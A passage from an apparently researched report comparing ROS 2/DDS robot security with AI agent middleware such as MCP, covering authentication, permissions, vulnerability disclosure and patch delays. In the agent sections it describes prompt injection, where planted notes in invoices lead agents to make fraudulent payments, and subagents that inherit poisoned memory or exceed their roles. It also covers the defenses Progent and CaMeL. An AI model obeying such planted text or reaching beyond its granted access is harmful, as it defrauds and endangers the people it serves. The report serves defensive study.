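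SROS2 would not stop an attack that uses a misleading sign in front of the camera, because the text would come from the genuine camera program. Dorzhiev also tried a filter that looked for suspicious instructions, which stopped all the known attacks but let through 58 of 570 disguised attempts, about 10%.

### Which lessons carry over

Secure defaults are probably the most useful lesson for agents. An MCP development kit could refuse to start a remote server without a login unless the developer marked it as public. The developer of a weather service would need one extra line of code to do that, and the company with the exposed customer database would have had a clear warning. Like the setting OX proposed, this single change to the kits could reach most new servers.

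The default should also be strict, since a permissive mode like ROS 2's hides mistakes. But strict checks can also cause common-mode failures. If an operator issues one-year certificates to 500 robots on the same day and nobody renews them, the programs on all 500 could stop accepting each other at the same moment. Spreading out the expiry dates would limit the damage.

Easy key handling matters as much for agents as for robots. If developers find OAuth too slow to set up, many will use a fixed key or no login. Hosting companies could make OAuth easier to set up by managing logins for all their customers, but they should avoid Drift's practice of storing every customer's tokens together.

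The practice of giving each agent its own identity also carries over. If ten agents share one key and an attacker steals it, the company has to stop all ten to shut the attacker out, and its records may not show which agent leaked the key. With separate credentials, it can cut off only the compromised agent. MCP does not give each agent a separate identity automatically. The web address that identifies a client names the application, so a thousand copies of the same agent can share it. A company that wants to tell them apart has to issue separate credentials itself.

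SROS2's single certificate authority is harder to copy. It works because one operator usually owns every part of the robot and can install the keys in advance. MCP clients and servers often belong to companies that have never dealt with each other, and 81 of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested passed access on to another service. A company could run its own authority for its internal agents and servers, but its agents would still need something like OAuth to connect to a supplier's servers.

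## Permissions: how far a hijacked component can reach

After a program proves its identity, the system still has to decide what it may do. If an attacker takes over a robot's camera program, that program's permissions determine whether the attacker can only see the camera's images or can also control the wheels. Permissions limit what an attacker gains from a break-in, but they don't make one less likely.

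### How DDS limits each program

With security on, each program on a DDS network relies on two files. The governance file covers the whole network. According to ROS 2's *Understanding the security keystore*, its settings include how to treat programs that have not authenticated, whether to encrypt discovery messages, and the default rules for topics. The permissions file covers one identity and lists the topics it may publish or read. A certificate authority signs both files, so a program cannot widen its permissions by editing them. As Fazzari explains, the permissions file also contains the name from the program's certificate, which stops one program from using a file issued to another.

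An operator can use separate certificate authorities for identities and permissions, but according to ROS 2's documentation, the same authority often handles both. Anyone who stole that authority's key could create identities and grant permissions.

Take an invented delivery robot with three programs:

| Program | May publish | May read | What a hijacker could do directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
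| Camera | Images | Nothing | Send false images, or none |
| Planner | Speed commands | Images | Drive the robot |
| Motor controller | Wheel status | Speed commands | Drive the robot |

If an attacker takes over the camera program and tries to send a speed command, the motor controller's DDS software refuses the connection. The camera's certificate is genuine, but its permissions file does not list the speed topic. The attacker can still send false images, because permissions don't check whether data is accurate, and the planner may steer the robot into a wall as a result.

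*ROS 2 Access Control Policies* (White and Fazzari, 2019) sets out the rules for writing these lists. A program may do only what its policy explicitly allows, and a denial always overrides a permission. An operator can therefore let a maintenance program read every topic except the camera images. White and Fazzari are wary of wildcards, which cover many names with one pattern. Because of how ROS 2 names translate into DDS names, a pattern meant for topics and services might also grant access to actions, which can move a robot.

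Even a simple program needs a fairly long list of permissions. ROS 2's tutorial *Setting access controls* restricts a demonstration node to one topic for its messages, but the node also needs permission for logging, settings and discovery. In strict mode, the node won't start if someone renames its topic at launch. The tutorial warns that "Security policies can quickly become confusing" and offers templates.

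Fazzari's design also called for a tool that would monitor a running robot and list the permissions it needed. This would save a lot of work, but the list would cover only what the robot did while being monitored. If the low-battery routine didn't run during that time, the list would omit the permissions for its topics, and the robot might fail the first time its battery ran down.

The software that checks permission files can also have flaws. Tenable's *CVE-2023-24011* (2025) describes how several vendors' DDS products misused the same function of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, when verifying signed permissions. An attacker with a valid certificate could have gained full control of a network that its owner believed was secure.

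### Permissions that outlast the task

In their 2022 paper *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, Deng, Xu and colleagues tested how well these limits hold after a break-in. They assumed that the owner of a group of robots had configured SROS2 correctly and that an attacker controlled one robot.

ROS 2 has more than 500,000 lines of code, too many to analyze exhaustively. The team mapped the parts that handle communication, removed the error checks, and reduced the rest to 23 key functions. They used these to build a formal model of a system with two nodes and two topics. A model checker, a program that searches a model's possible states, then looked for violations of six requirements drawn from ROS 2's official threat model. In simplified form, one requirement was:

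at all times, for every node i and topic j: owner(i, j) = actual(i, j)

Here owner(i, j) is 1 if the owner currently allows node i to publish on topic j, and actual(i, j) is 1 if DDS lets it do so; otherwise each is 0. The checker found sequences of events after which the two values differed. Deng and colleagues designed the method to report only violations that the system could really reach, but they could not show that they had found them all.

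They identified four weaknesses, present in all three ROS 2 versions they examined:

| Weakness | Consequence | Possible repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An old permissions file stays valid after the owner issues a new one | A robot can keep access that it should have lost | Revoke the old certificate |
| DDS loads permissions only when a program joins the network | A running program keeps its old access | Make programs leave and rejoin |
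| By default, some messages carry a signature but no encryption | An observer can work out which programs communicate | Correct the default |
| Official sample files list more than each program needs | A robot can learn about other robots' access from its own file | Write narrower files |

The first two rows matter most for hijacking, and both concern changes over time. In a simulated airport, each cleaning robot had access to the automatic doors in the zone it was cleaning, and normally lost that access when it moved on. A hijacked robot that kept its old permissions eventually controlled the doors in every zone where it had worked, and closed them on other robots.

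The team also ran a warehouse task on three real TurtleBot3 robots. The hijacked robot sent false position reports in another robot's name, and the central planner used them to plan that robot's route. The victim crashed into walls and other robots when its obstacle avoidance was off. Turning on this simple safety feature prevented the crashes, but the victim stopped working because the planner's commands conflicted with what its own sensors detected.

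#### The maintainers' response

The team reported the first two weaknesses publicly in October 2021. In the discussion under *Security vulnerabilities due to the lack of revocation and validation processes* (victomteng1997, 2021), a maintainer agreed with the description of the old files and asked for a working demonstration, which arrived in February 2022. The maintainer was less convinced by the point about running programs, and asked how an attacker would get in and what change the team wanted.

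According to the body of the team's paper, the development version of ROS 2 had instructions for revoking certificates by hand, but a complete, automatic solution did not yet exist. The abstract, however, states that SROS2 has "implemented" the suggested mitigation. Canonical's *ROS 2 Humble security* reports that since the Humble release, operators have been able to include a list of revoked certificates with a program's security files. The public report was still open in February 2025.

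Revocation is a clumsy way to withdraw a single permission. To stop a cleaning robot from opening one door, the owner has to revoke the robot's whole certificate, issue another and send the updated revocation list to every machine that might receive messages from it. Permissions files also have expiry dates. The sample file in ROS 2's tutorial lasts ten years, but an owner could instead issue files that last a day. A server could easily sign 500 files a day for 500 robots, but each robot would have to be online to receive its file and restart its programs to load it.

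Deng and colleagues proposed encrypting each message so that only the recipients the owner currently allows can read it. Recipients would also discard messages from any sender not on the owner's list. Because the other robots enforce the permissions, a hijacked robot gains nothing by keeping an old permissions file. The physical attacks failed when the team repeated them with this defense in place, but the defense cannot stop a hijacked robot from flooding the network with traffic.

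### Programs that escape their limits

Three years later, Xia, Gao and Shi's *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems* looked at robots that run software from several parties. Of the 54 open-source ROS 2 projects they checked, 45 used packages from outside developers. For their analysis, they assumed that one such package was malicious.

A ROS 2 node is supposed to inherit the restrictions of the node that creates it. Xia and colleagues found that a malicious node could instead create nodes that ran without SROS2's protection or, if another program's security files had leaked, with that program's access.

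They also found that the permissions are coarse. Access to a topic covers every message on it, and a subscriber cannot tell which of the permitted publishers sent a message. SROS2 also does not track data from one topic to the next. For example, a navigation program might be allowed to read a private map of a hospital and to publish error reports that anyone can read. If it includes map locations in those reports, the map leaks without any program exceeding its permissions.

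On robots that run both ROS 1 and ROS 2, a program called a bridge passes messages between the two. ROS 1 has no access control, so the bridge can provide a way around SROS2.

These findings come from simulations, including one of an office with two robots and two doors, that used popular ROS packages. Xia and colleagues reported the findings to the ROS 2 developers, whose management committee acknowledged and discussed them. The researchers also proposed defenses, including a tool that checks packages for clashing topic names, since two packages that use the same name can end up reading each other's messages.

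In both studies, the restricted software could influence which restrictions applied to it. A hijacked robot controlled which signed file it loaded, and a malicious node controlled how its child processes started. The signatures were valid, but they proved only that the owner had once approved a set of permissions for some component.

### The Shark vacuums

In 2026, a mistake in SharkNinja's cloud permissions meant that someone who stole one Shark vacuum's certificate could control others. Each connected vacuum used its certificate to identify itself to Amazon's cloud, where it had its own inbox for settings and commands. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) explains that SharkNinja's access policy also allowed that certificate to be used to send commands to other Shark machines' inboxes in the same cloud region.

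A researcher known as tokay0 discovered the vulnerability after extracting the certificate from a vacuum. That took physical access to one machine, but the rest worked remotely. Depending on the model, an intruder could have watched through another vacuum's camera, copied its map of the home or read its Wi-Fi password. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, quotes a security tester who called the flaw a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure".

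The reported numbers are easy to misread:

| What was counted | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Shark serial numbers seen in one region in 24 hours | 1,517,605 |
| Machines whose replies suggested that they supported remote commands | 673,816 |
| Machines the researcher tested | 2 |
| Customers' machines known to have been broken into | None |

Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that the researcher owned both of the tested machines. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) confirms that tokay0 only observed the others communicating with the cloud. So the figure of 673,816 is an estimate of how many machines in that region were vulnerable, based on two tests and a common type of reply. The researcher wrote that "It is difficult to estimate the exact number of affected devices", and that it was even harder to tell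 which machines held the overly powerful certificates. But the number of machines with those certificates hardly matters for the fleet's safety, because an attacker needed only one such certificate.

Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that the researcher tokay0 told SharkNinja about the flaw on March 1 and published it in July, after the company had missed its own target date for a fix. tokay0 recorded the flaw as patched on July 20, and SharkNinja said it had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability". Owners did not have to install anything because the policy was in the company's cloud.

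DJI's Romo vacuums had a similar authorization flaw in February, which exposed about 6,700 machines, according to Tom's Hardware. In terms of the beta factor, β, such permissions create an avoidable shared cause of failure. A certificate stolen from one SharkNinja vacuum could have given access to hundreds of thousands, even though each had its own identity and key. A correct policy would have limited the certificate to the vacuum it came from.

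### Limits on an agent

Developers limit agents in several ways, and each leaves a different gap.

An approval prompt requires a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. This works well for rare and serious actions, but less well for routine ones. If a company's agents handle 200 tasks a day with four prompts per task, someone has to answer 800 prompts. At ten seconds each, that takes over two hours, and a tired clerk is likely to start clicking "yes" without reading. Even an attentive clerk may not notice that one digit of a supplier's account number has changed.

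An allowlist names the tools an agent may use. It takes almost no effort to enforce, but a listed tool can do much more than the task requires. For example, an agent that needs to email one customer gets a tool that can email anybody. A tool may also change after it is approved, as happened with the connectors for Claude and ChatGPT.

Scoped tokens limit what the agent's credential can do. A read-only token for the accounting database can't be used to make payments, whichever agent or gateway presents it, because the database itself checks the scope. This is one of the few limits that still hold if an attacker takes over the middleware. But the operator can use only the scopes the service offers, and many services don't offer one as narrow as "pay this supplier up to $500".

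A sandbox confines the programs an agent runs to certain files and network addresses. It can also reduce permission prompts, since there is less need to ask about actions that can't reach anything important. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. However, a sandbox won't stop a fraudulent payment made through a payment tool the agent is supposed to use.

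### Separating instructions from data

Two research systems from 2025 try to fit these limits more closely to the task. Both leave the model unchanged and control what happens to its proposals. Their developers tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while some of the text they read contains planted instructions.

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary software to check each tool call against rules about its inputs. A rule might allow payments only to listed accounts and only below a certain amount. In the first version of the paper, Progent cut the success rate of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark from 41.2% to 2.2%, with little loss in completed tasks.

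The failures behind the remaining rate of 2.2% are probably repeatable, because the rules are fixed. An attack that succeeds because the rules don't cover it will probably succeed again whenever the model obeys the planted text, and every agent with the same rules would have the same gap. The result also depends on good rules written for the benchmark's tasks, and a company with hundreds of tools would have to write its own.

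CaMeL goes further. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. If a clerk asks an agent to pay an invoice, CaMeL works roughly as follows:

1. One model reads only the clerk's request and writes a short program: open the invoice, find the amount, look up the supplier's account, pay.
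2. A separate model with no access to tools reads the invoice and returns the amount.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and keeps a record of where each value came from.
4. Before the payment, the interpreter checks a policy, for example that the account number must come from the company's own records.

A note on the invoice cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program had no access to the invoice. If the note supplies a different account number, the interpreter has a record of where the number came from and blocks the payment. But a false amount on the invoice could still get through unless a policy covers amounts too. CaMeL also does not prevent planted text from distorting a summary that a person reads and believes.

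CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defense. The defense hinders some tasks more than others. Paying invoices takes much the same steps every time, so a program written in advance works well. A request such as "do whatever the customer asks in this email" is much harder, because the right steps depend on text that CaMeL keeps away from the planning model.

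### What subagents inherit

An agent can also create subagents as needed and hand them parts of a task. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) examined what subagents receive from their parent. They found weaknesses in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, and confirmed them with models from five other vendors. This is good evidence that the weaknesses lie in the framework, but it does not show that other frameworks share them.

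Cai and colleagues found four kinds of weakness. A subagent could inherit its parent's memory without restriction, including any malicious instructions the parent had picked up. The subagent could use tools and data that its role did not require. After it started, its copy of the memory could diverge from the parent's. It could also shut down another subagent that it had no authority over.

Planted text is more likely to succeed when subagents inherit everything from their parent agent. Suppose an agent reads an invoice containing a planted note and passes its whole memory to five subagents, each with a 50% chance of obeying the note. If their responses are independent, the chance that at least one obeys is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If the parent passes on only the invoice number and the amount, the subagents never see the note.

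The subagents' outdated memory resembles the SROS2 flaw in which running programs kept their old permissions. An owner who deletes a malicious instruction from the parent agent may wrongly assume that the subagents have lost it too.

To define correct behavior, Cai and colleagues state rules that a framework should never break. The rule for tools and data is:

Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))

Here b is a subagent, ρ(b) is its role, and τ(ρ(b)) is the set of resources that the role permits. The subagent's actual access must stay within that set. This would prevent a subagent with the role "invoice reader" from making payments. By itself, though, it would not prevent a hijacked invoice reader from creating a subagent with the role "payment clerk". For that, a framework needs a limit based on the parent, a:

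Access(b) ⊆ Access(a)

With both rules in force, access can only shrink as a chain of subagents grows. ROS 2's inheritance was meant to have this effect, but Xia and colleagues found ways around it. The drawback of the parent rule is that an agent coordinating invoice readers and payment clerks would have to hold the permissions of both, even though it may read more untrusted text than any of them. It might be safer for a separate service to create the payment clerk and accept only an invoice number from the coordinator.

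Cai and colleagues propose a registry of what each agent may do, with a check before every access. They also propose giving each subagent only the memory its role requires, and using revision numbers to keep copies of the memory consistent.

### Fixed lists and changing tasks

The basic rules of DDS access control suit agents well. Agent developers can deny access by default, let denials override permissions and give each component its own permission list. But an agent's list is harder to write in advance than a robot's. A delivery robot's camera will still be publishing images next year, so an engineer can list its topics before it leaves the factory. An office agent may need the calendar in the morning, the payroll system at noon and an unfamiliar website in the afternoon.

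Suppose a company gives such an agent a fixed list of 20 tools, and a typical task needs three. An attacker who hijacks the agent during a typical task gets 17 tools that the task did not need. Cutting the list to the eight most common tools removes some of that risk, but perhaps one task in ten then stops for lack of a tool. Staff will probably complain about the interruptions long before anyone notices an attack, and the company will add tools back to the list.

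ROS developers have faced a milder version of this problem. White and Fazzari point out that operators can rename topics when they start a robot, but its permissions stay fixed, and that software cannot reliably determine everything a program will need from its source code. They suggest that each node come with a manifest of what it normally needs. An MCP server already publishes a list of its tools, but the operator still has to decide which of them a particular task requires.

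The airport cleaning robots in Deng and colleagues' simulation may therefore be a better precedent than robots with fixed jobs, because their permissions changed with every task. SROS2 could grant them access to a new zone but did not reliably end their access to the old one. An agent that receives new permissions for each task and never loses them will end up with access to all 20 tools, however carefully someone approved each one. Tokens that expire when the task ends would prevent this build-up if the service receiving them enforces the expiry. The agent's own software should not be responsible for giving up its access, because an attacker may control it by then.

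A person can choose the permissions for a few important tasks a day, but a company with thousands of tasks will want a model to do it. If the model picks the tools from the clerk's request alone, before anyone opens the invoice, a note on the invoice cannot mislead it. If the agent asks for the payment tool only after reading the invoice, the request might come from the clerk's task or from the note, so that is a good time to use one of the clerk's limited approvals.

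## Disclosure and repair: whether fixes reach every system

Narrow permissions limit what an attacker gains from a flaw, but the flaw remains in each running system until a repair reaches it. With shared middleware, that usually takes four handoffs. Whoever finds the flaw tells the component's maintainers, who write a fix. The maintainers pass the fixed version to downstream projects, whose developers put it into their own products. Those developers tell the operators, who install the new version on their running systems.

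If a fix had to pass through four handoffs and each worked for 80% of systems, only about 41% (0.8⁴) would receive it. Perfecting any one handoff would raise that to 51%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a good upstream fix can leave most of a fleet unrepaired.

A cloud service can skip most of this chain, as SharkNinja did when it corrected its access policy, but the fix can still be slow. SharkNinja's took 141 days, and Tom's Hardware was still describing the flaw as unpatched three days before the correction.

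In its 2015 *Good Practice Guide on Vulnerability Disclosure*, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, listed companies that ignore reports and users who are slow to install patches among the main challenges.

### How CISA coordinated the DDS repairs

Maggi and colleagues reported their DDS findings privately to the affected vendors over several months and also took them to CISA. One vendor, ADLINK, already knew about them because it had worked with the researchers.

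On November 11, 2021, CISA published one advisory, ICSA-21-315-02, for all six products. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *[Control systems] Multiple Data Distribution Service Implementations security advisory* (2021) passed it on four days later. An operator unsure which DDS product a machine contained could check one page instead of six.

| Product | Affected versions | Advice to users |
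| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyclone DDS | Before 0.8.0 | Install the latest patches |
| Fast DDS | Before 2.4.0 | Install the latest patches |
| OpenDDS | Before 3.18.1 | Update to 3.18.1 or later |
| CoreDX DDS | Before 5.9.1 | Download 5.9.1 or later, which requires a login |
| Connext DDS | 4.2x to 6.1.0 for the main products | Get patches from the customer portal or support staff |
| GurumDDS | All | Contact the company |

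Gurum Networks did not respond to CISA, so the repair process stopped before a fix could reach its customers. The CoreDX and Connext fixes could still fail to reach some systems at a later step. A hospital that buys a machine with Connext inside may have no account with Connext's maker, and has to wait for the machine's manufacturer to act.

It was also unclear whether Fast DDS was fully fixed. CISA listed only versions before 2.4.0 as affected, but *Cybersecurity in the ROS 2 communication middleware*, a post by the researchers who found the vulnerabilities, described the Fast DDS mitigation as work in progress.

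A coordinator can contact only the vendors it knows about. Alias Robotics' *Improving the security of Data Distribution Service (DDS) for ROS 2* reports that researchers scanning the internet found a seventh vendor's DDS product, which they had not known existed. The DDS developer that had left its build system open never answered the researchers, even when they tried to reach it through vulnerability brokers and emergency response teams.

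#### The public dispute

When Alias Robotics issued a press release about the flaws, Open Robotics, the nonprofit that maintained ROS, replied in the trade publication Robotics 24/7 that "most or all of the issues have been addressed" and that nobody had documented an attack. It said that ROS 2 did not support OpenDDS, that GurumDDS had only community support, and that the ROS community could not repair Connext directly because it was proprietary. The other three of the 13 flaws were in Cyclone DDS and Fast DDS.

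Katherine Scott, Open Robotics' developer advocate, made the fair criticism that a more useful announcement would have told users how to update. Scott also said that the flaws were in vendors' products and not in the DDS specification, but CISA's advisory describes one flaw as originating in the standard.

Alias Robotics also overstated its case. It claimed that more than 650 devices were vulnerable, but the joint scan had found 643 exposed hosts and confirmed the flaws in only some of them. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the firm's co-founder, told Robotics 24/7 that Open Robotics had never contacted the team and that some of the proposed solutions did not work.

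Alias Robotics' and Open Robotics' lists of 13 flaws also differed from CISA's. Both counted three flaws in GurumDDS, while CISA counted two. Alias Robotics' third was the product's use of an unmaintained library. CISA listed one flaw in CoreDX, which the other two lists omitted. A CoreDX customer who relied on the ROS community's list could have missed the need to update.

### Why a flaw in a specification is harder to close

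A vendor can fix a programming error in its own code by publishing a new version. Vendors could only make the reflection flaw harder to exploit, because a full fix would break the DDS standard.

For a full repair, the members of OMG, the standards body, have to agree on a new rule, each vendor has to implement it, and operators then have to upgrade all the machines that communicate with each other. If a factory with 500 robots cannot upgrade 50 of them until next year, it has to either let the other 450 keep accepting the old messages, which leaves the flaw in place, or cut off the 50. OMG's record on the handshake that reveals permissions suggests that even agreeing on a rule can take years, since OMG learned of that problem in 2017 and deferred the repair again in 2024.

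A standards body can at least prepare for such reports. OASIS's *Vulnerability Handling and Disclosure Policy* covers flaws in both specifications and software, and lets members keep a report confidential during an embargo period, although OASIS normally works in the open.

MCP is in a better position than DDS because one project maintains both the specification and the official kits and can correct them together, as it did with the July 2026 revision. But MCP also faces the factory's dilemma, since clients still skip the revision's new check on an authorization server's name if the server does not support it.

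### The ROS 2 disclosure policy

Open Robotics' *ROS 2 Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (REP 2006) gives people who find a flaw one private email address for reporting it. The security officers normally respond within two business days, then send a risk assessment and, where possible, a date for the fix. Both sides keep the flaw confidential until a fix is out or 90 days have passed, unless they agree otherwise. If a flaw has a wide impact, the officers may bring in a neutral coordinator.

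The policy includes a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. It prohibits testing a working robot without its owner's consent, because someone could get hurt.

REP 2006 formally covers only a defined set of ROS 2 packages. It anticipates that companies will start selling ROS-based robots before they have any way to receive vulnerability reports, so it offers best-effort help in finding the right contact, which is useful only if that contact responds.

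Even one company's response to a disclosure can vary widely. In 2025, Unitree stopped answering researchers who had found a flaw in its robots, and they decided to publish, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Unitree then announced that it had completed most of the fixes.

Unitree handled the 2026 flaws in the G1 EDU much better. It released firmware on September 1, five days after Laflamme published the flaws. The firmware reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not tested it. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Laflamme praised the company's quick response and received $6,700 in rewards. By contrast, Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, listed no solution for three serious flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use.

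The 90-day limit puts pressure on maintainers, but nothing forces them to finish a repair. The public report about outdated SROS2 permissions was still open more than three years after Deng and colleagues filed it.

### The 83 disputed CVEs

The CVE catalogue is meant to help operators identify what they need to repair, but it can also list flaws that probably do not exist. By April 2024 MITRE, which runs the CVE program, had assigned 83 CVE numbers to supposed flaws in ROS and ROS 2 that two academic researchers had reported.

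In *83 bogus CVEs assigned to Robot Operating System (ROS)*, Esler (2024), who worked at Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, objected that the CVE descriptions were vague and came with no evidence. One entry described a version of ROS running on Python 3, which that version did not support. According to some entries, the ROS 2 developers were going to provide a fix, but they said privately that nobody had contacted them and that the flaws were probably not real.

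Patel (2024), one of the two researchers, said in a reply under the same title that the team had attacked real robots in a laboratory and would publish the details later. Patel offered to ask for the entries to be withdrawn if outside experts remained unconvinced. Patel also made the fair point that some companies still use versions of ROS that the project no longer supports.

NVD's *CVE-2024-30686* (2024) records that MITRE published this entry, one of the 83, on April 9, later marked it as disputed, and withdrew it on May 26 for lack of reasonable evidence. NVD's *CVE-2024-30708* (2024) shows that MITRE modified another entry one second later, which suggests that it was working through a batch.

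For those 47 days, an operator who trusted the catalogue might have searched for a patch that nobody was writing. Esler advised Patel to use REP 2006 in future. Following it would have sent the reports to ROS developers first, but a finder can still report directly to MITRE.

*Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, a post about an earlier collection of robot flaws, argued that many flaws never reach the CVE list and that the list's entries lack information about fixes.

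### The December 2026 robot database

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, published an open database of known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software on December 2, 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarizes the first analysis of the database, which covers 1,134 records and uses data up to November 16. Of the 255 robot-specific records, 127 (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of AI software records.

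This gap is hard to interpret because Modern Robotics & A.I. does not report how the database separates robots from AI software, how many AI records it has, or what it accepts as confirmation. A fix can also exist without public evidence. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can read the corrected code, but robot makers often send firmware only to customers. Even Unitree's September firmware could reasonably go in either column.

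Still, unrecorded fixes would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. For robots to reach a 90% fix rate, about 103 of the 128 records without a confirmed fix would need to have an unrecorded one.

The share also depends on which records are counted. If a single unresponsive manufacturer accounted for 50 of the unconfirmed records, the share for everyone else would be 62%. Adding 83 weak reports like those of 2024, none with a fix, would lower the share from 50% to 38% even if no robot had changed.

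The security company VicOne helped build the database and benefits if robots look neglected, though this does not make the figures wrong. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the Robotic Hacking Community "vendor-neutral", but the community describes its hacking village as the work of VicOne researchers. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, VicOne also handles reports of flaws in robots and their middleware as part of the CVE program.

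The 90% figure offers little reassurance to users of agent middleware, because only three of the ten products in OX Security's list had a patch when OX published it. Both figures measure whether a fix exists, not how many systems have installed it.

### Who receives reports about agent middleware

Someone who finds a security flaw in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) reports it through a private form on GitHub, which the project has enabled for the specification and every official software development kit. If they cannot reach the right maintainer, the project's security group can help.

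Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* excludes the project's example servers from security reporting because they are for teaching. A company that copies one into a live product should therefore not count on anyone upstream to fix it.

The main frameworks have their own arrangements for vulnerability reports. Microsoft takes reports about its software at a central security response center, and LangChain has used an outside bug-bounty platform, huntr, for its open-source packages. An agent may contain code from all three projects, and OX's researchers found that it is not always obvious which one is at fault.

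The Model Context Protocol project also publicly lists intentional behaviors that it does not accept as vulnerabilities. This saves time for reporters and maintainers, but a complaint about the design may stop at the first handoff. After Anthropic declined to change the design, OX Security made over 30 separate disclosures to get individual products repaired. It also told Anthropic that it planned to publish, and Anthropic did not object.

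#### One flaw, many numbers

A flaw in a shared design can receive a separate CVE number for each product. The DDS reflection flaw has four, and its severity scores also differ by source, with 7.5 out of 10 from CISA, 8.2 from Cabral Berenfus and 8.6 from the finders' post. The MCP weakness has 17 CVE numbers across different products and none for the kits.

Other industries have used one number for a problem like this. In 2023, many vendors tracked a denial-of-service weakness in HTTP/2, a protocol that web browsers and servers use, as CVE-2023-44487. This made the common cause obvious, but a single entry is poorly suited to recording which products have a fix. The catalogue could do both if each product's entry linked to a parent entry for the design. An operator could then search for the parent and find every affected product.

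### What EU law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect their products' security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation or incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a flaw, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. For an incident, it is due a month after the fuller notification. Manufacturers send the reports to a national response team and ENISA, and must also inform affected users.

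The Act has lighter rules for open-source stewards, organizations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. The Linux Foundation might count as one for MCP. Stewards must report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development, and severe incidents that affect systems they provide for developers. Regulators cannot fine them. Read literally, the article that imposes these duties applies only from December 2027, like most of the Act, so manufacturers are the only group that the September date clearly binds.

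These duties would have had little effect on most of the ROS record. CISA knew of no public exploits for the 13 DDS flaws, so manufacturers would probably not have had to report them. A manufacturer would not have to report the MCP design weakness either, unless it learned that attackers were exploiting the weakness in its product.

A poisoned release is more likely to count as a severe incident, because the Act's definition includes events that can introduce malicious code into a product. But the malicious versions of Microsoft Agent Framework were gone within an hour. A warning due within 24 hours would come too late to stop people from downloading such versions, though it could still prompt users to replace stolen credentials.

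### Fast updates or slow ones

Automatic updates shorten the last step, getting a released fix onto running systems, but they deliver malicious releases just as quickly. The best time to wait before installing an update depends on how soon attackers exploit published flaws and how soon someone notices a malicious release.

The security company VulnCheck tracks the first of these. In its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the median time from a flaw's CVE publication to its listing as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. The median covers only exploited flaws, which are a small minority. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, 14 (1.3%) had confirmed attacks, about the same as the overall rate.

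A rough calculation shows what a delay costs. If attacks began at a constant rate after publication, the share of these flaws under attack within d days, for a median of m days, would be

1 − 2^(−d/m)

| Delay before updating | Median of 120 days | Median of 80 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 3 days | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| 30 days | 16% | 23% |

The real figures for short delays are higher, because attackers exploit some flaws before or soon after publication, as they did with Langflow. Attacks may also begin well before VulnCheck lists them.

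By contrast, a one-day delay would have avoided nearly all the risk from the malicious packages described earlier. Waiting 30 days would have added almost no protection against them but left systems open to perhaps a quarter of the flaws that attackers went on to exploit. Longer delays do help against better-hidden attacks. In 2024, a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, went unnoticed for about five weeks.

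#### Pinning, delay and provenance

A short delay is one of three common precautions, and each leaves a different gap.

| Precaution | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pin every package to an exact, checked version | New releases do not install themselves | Repairs do not install themselves either |
| Wait a day or more before updating | Most short-lived poisoned releases | Attackers exploit a new flaw during the wait |
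| Require signed provenance | Packages that did not come from the official build system | An attacker takes over the build system |

Pinning works only if it covers the dependencies too. A developer who pinned Agent Framework could still have received new versions of the packages it installs. The software also has to check that it received the version it requested, which the four coding agents in the Plugin4Shell case did not do properly. And someone has to update the pin when a fix comes out, because a team that pins everything and then forgets about it will go without the fix indefinitely.

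Signed provenance is a record of which source code and build system produced a package. An installer that rejects packages without a valid record would block one that a thief uploaded directly with a stolen publishing token. The October attack on LiteLLM went through the project's own release system, so signed provenance would not have stopped it.

A company that normally waits a day before installing updates needs an exception for urgent repairs, but attackers could exploit it by labeling a poisoned release as a critical security fix. A maintainer's announcement is therefore weak evidence of urgency. In the March attack on LiteLLM, someone used the project owner's account to close the public warning. It would be safer to skip the delay only when a separate body, such as CISA, reports that attackers are using the flaw.

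If everyone waited, malicious packages might also take longer to discover. Security companies' scans would still catch some, as they did with Agent Framework, but a user was the first to tell PyPI about the March attack on LiteLLM. It makes sense for a few isolated test machines with no valuable credentials to update immediately while the rest of the fleet waits.

### What agent developers can borrow

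A named contact is the easiest part of the ROS 2 policy to copy. MCP already has one, but the small projects built on MCP need one more. LangFlow's maintainers took 66 days to acknowledge OX's report directly, so a published address and a promise to respond within two business days would have been an improvement.

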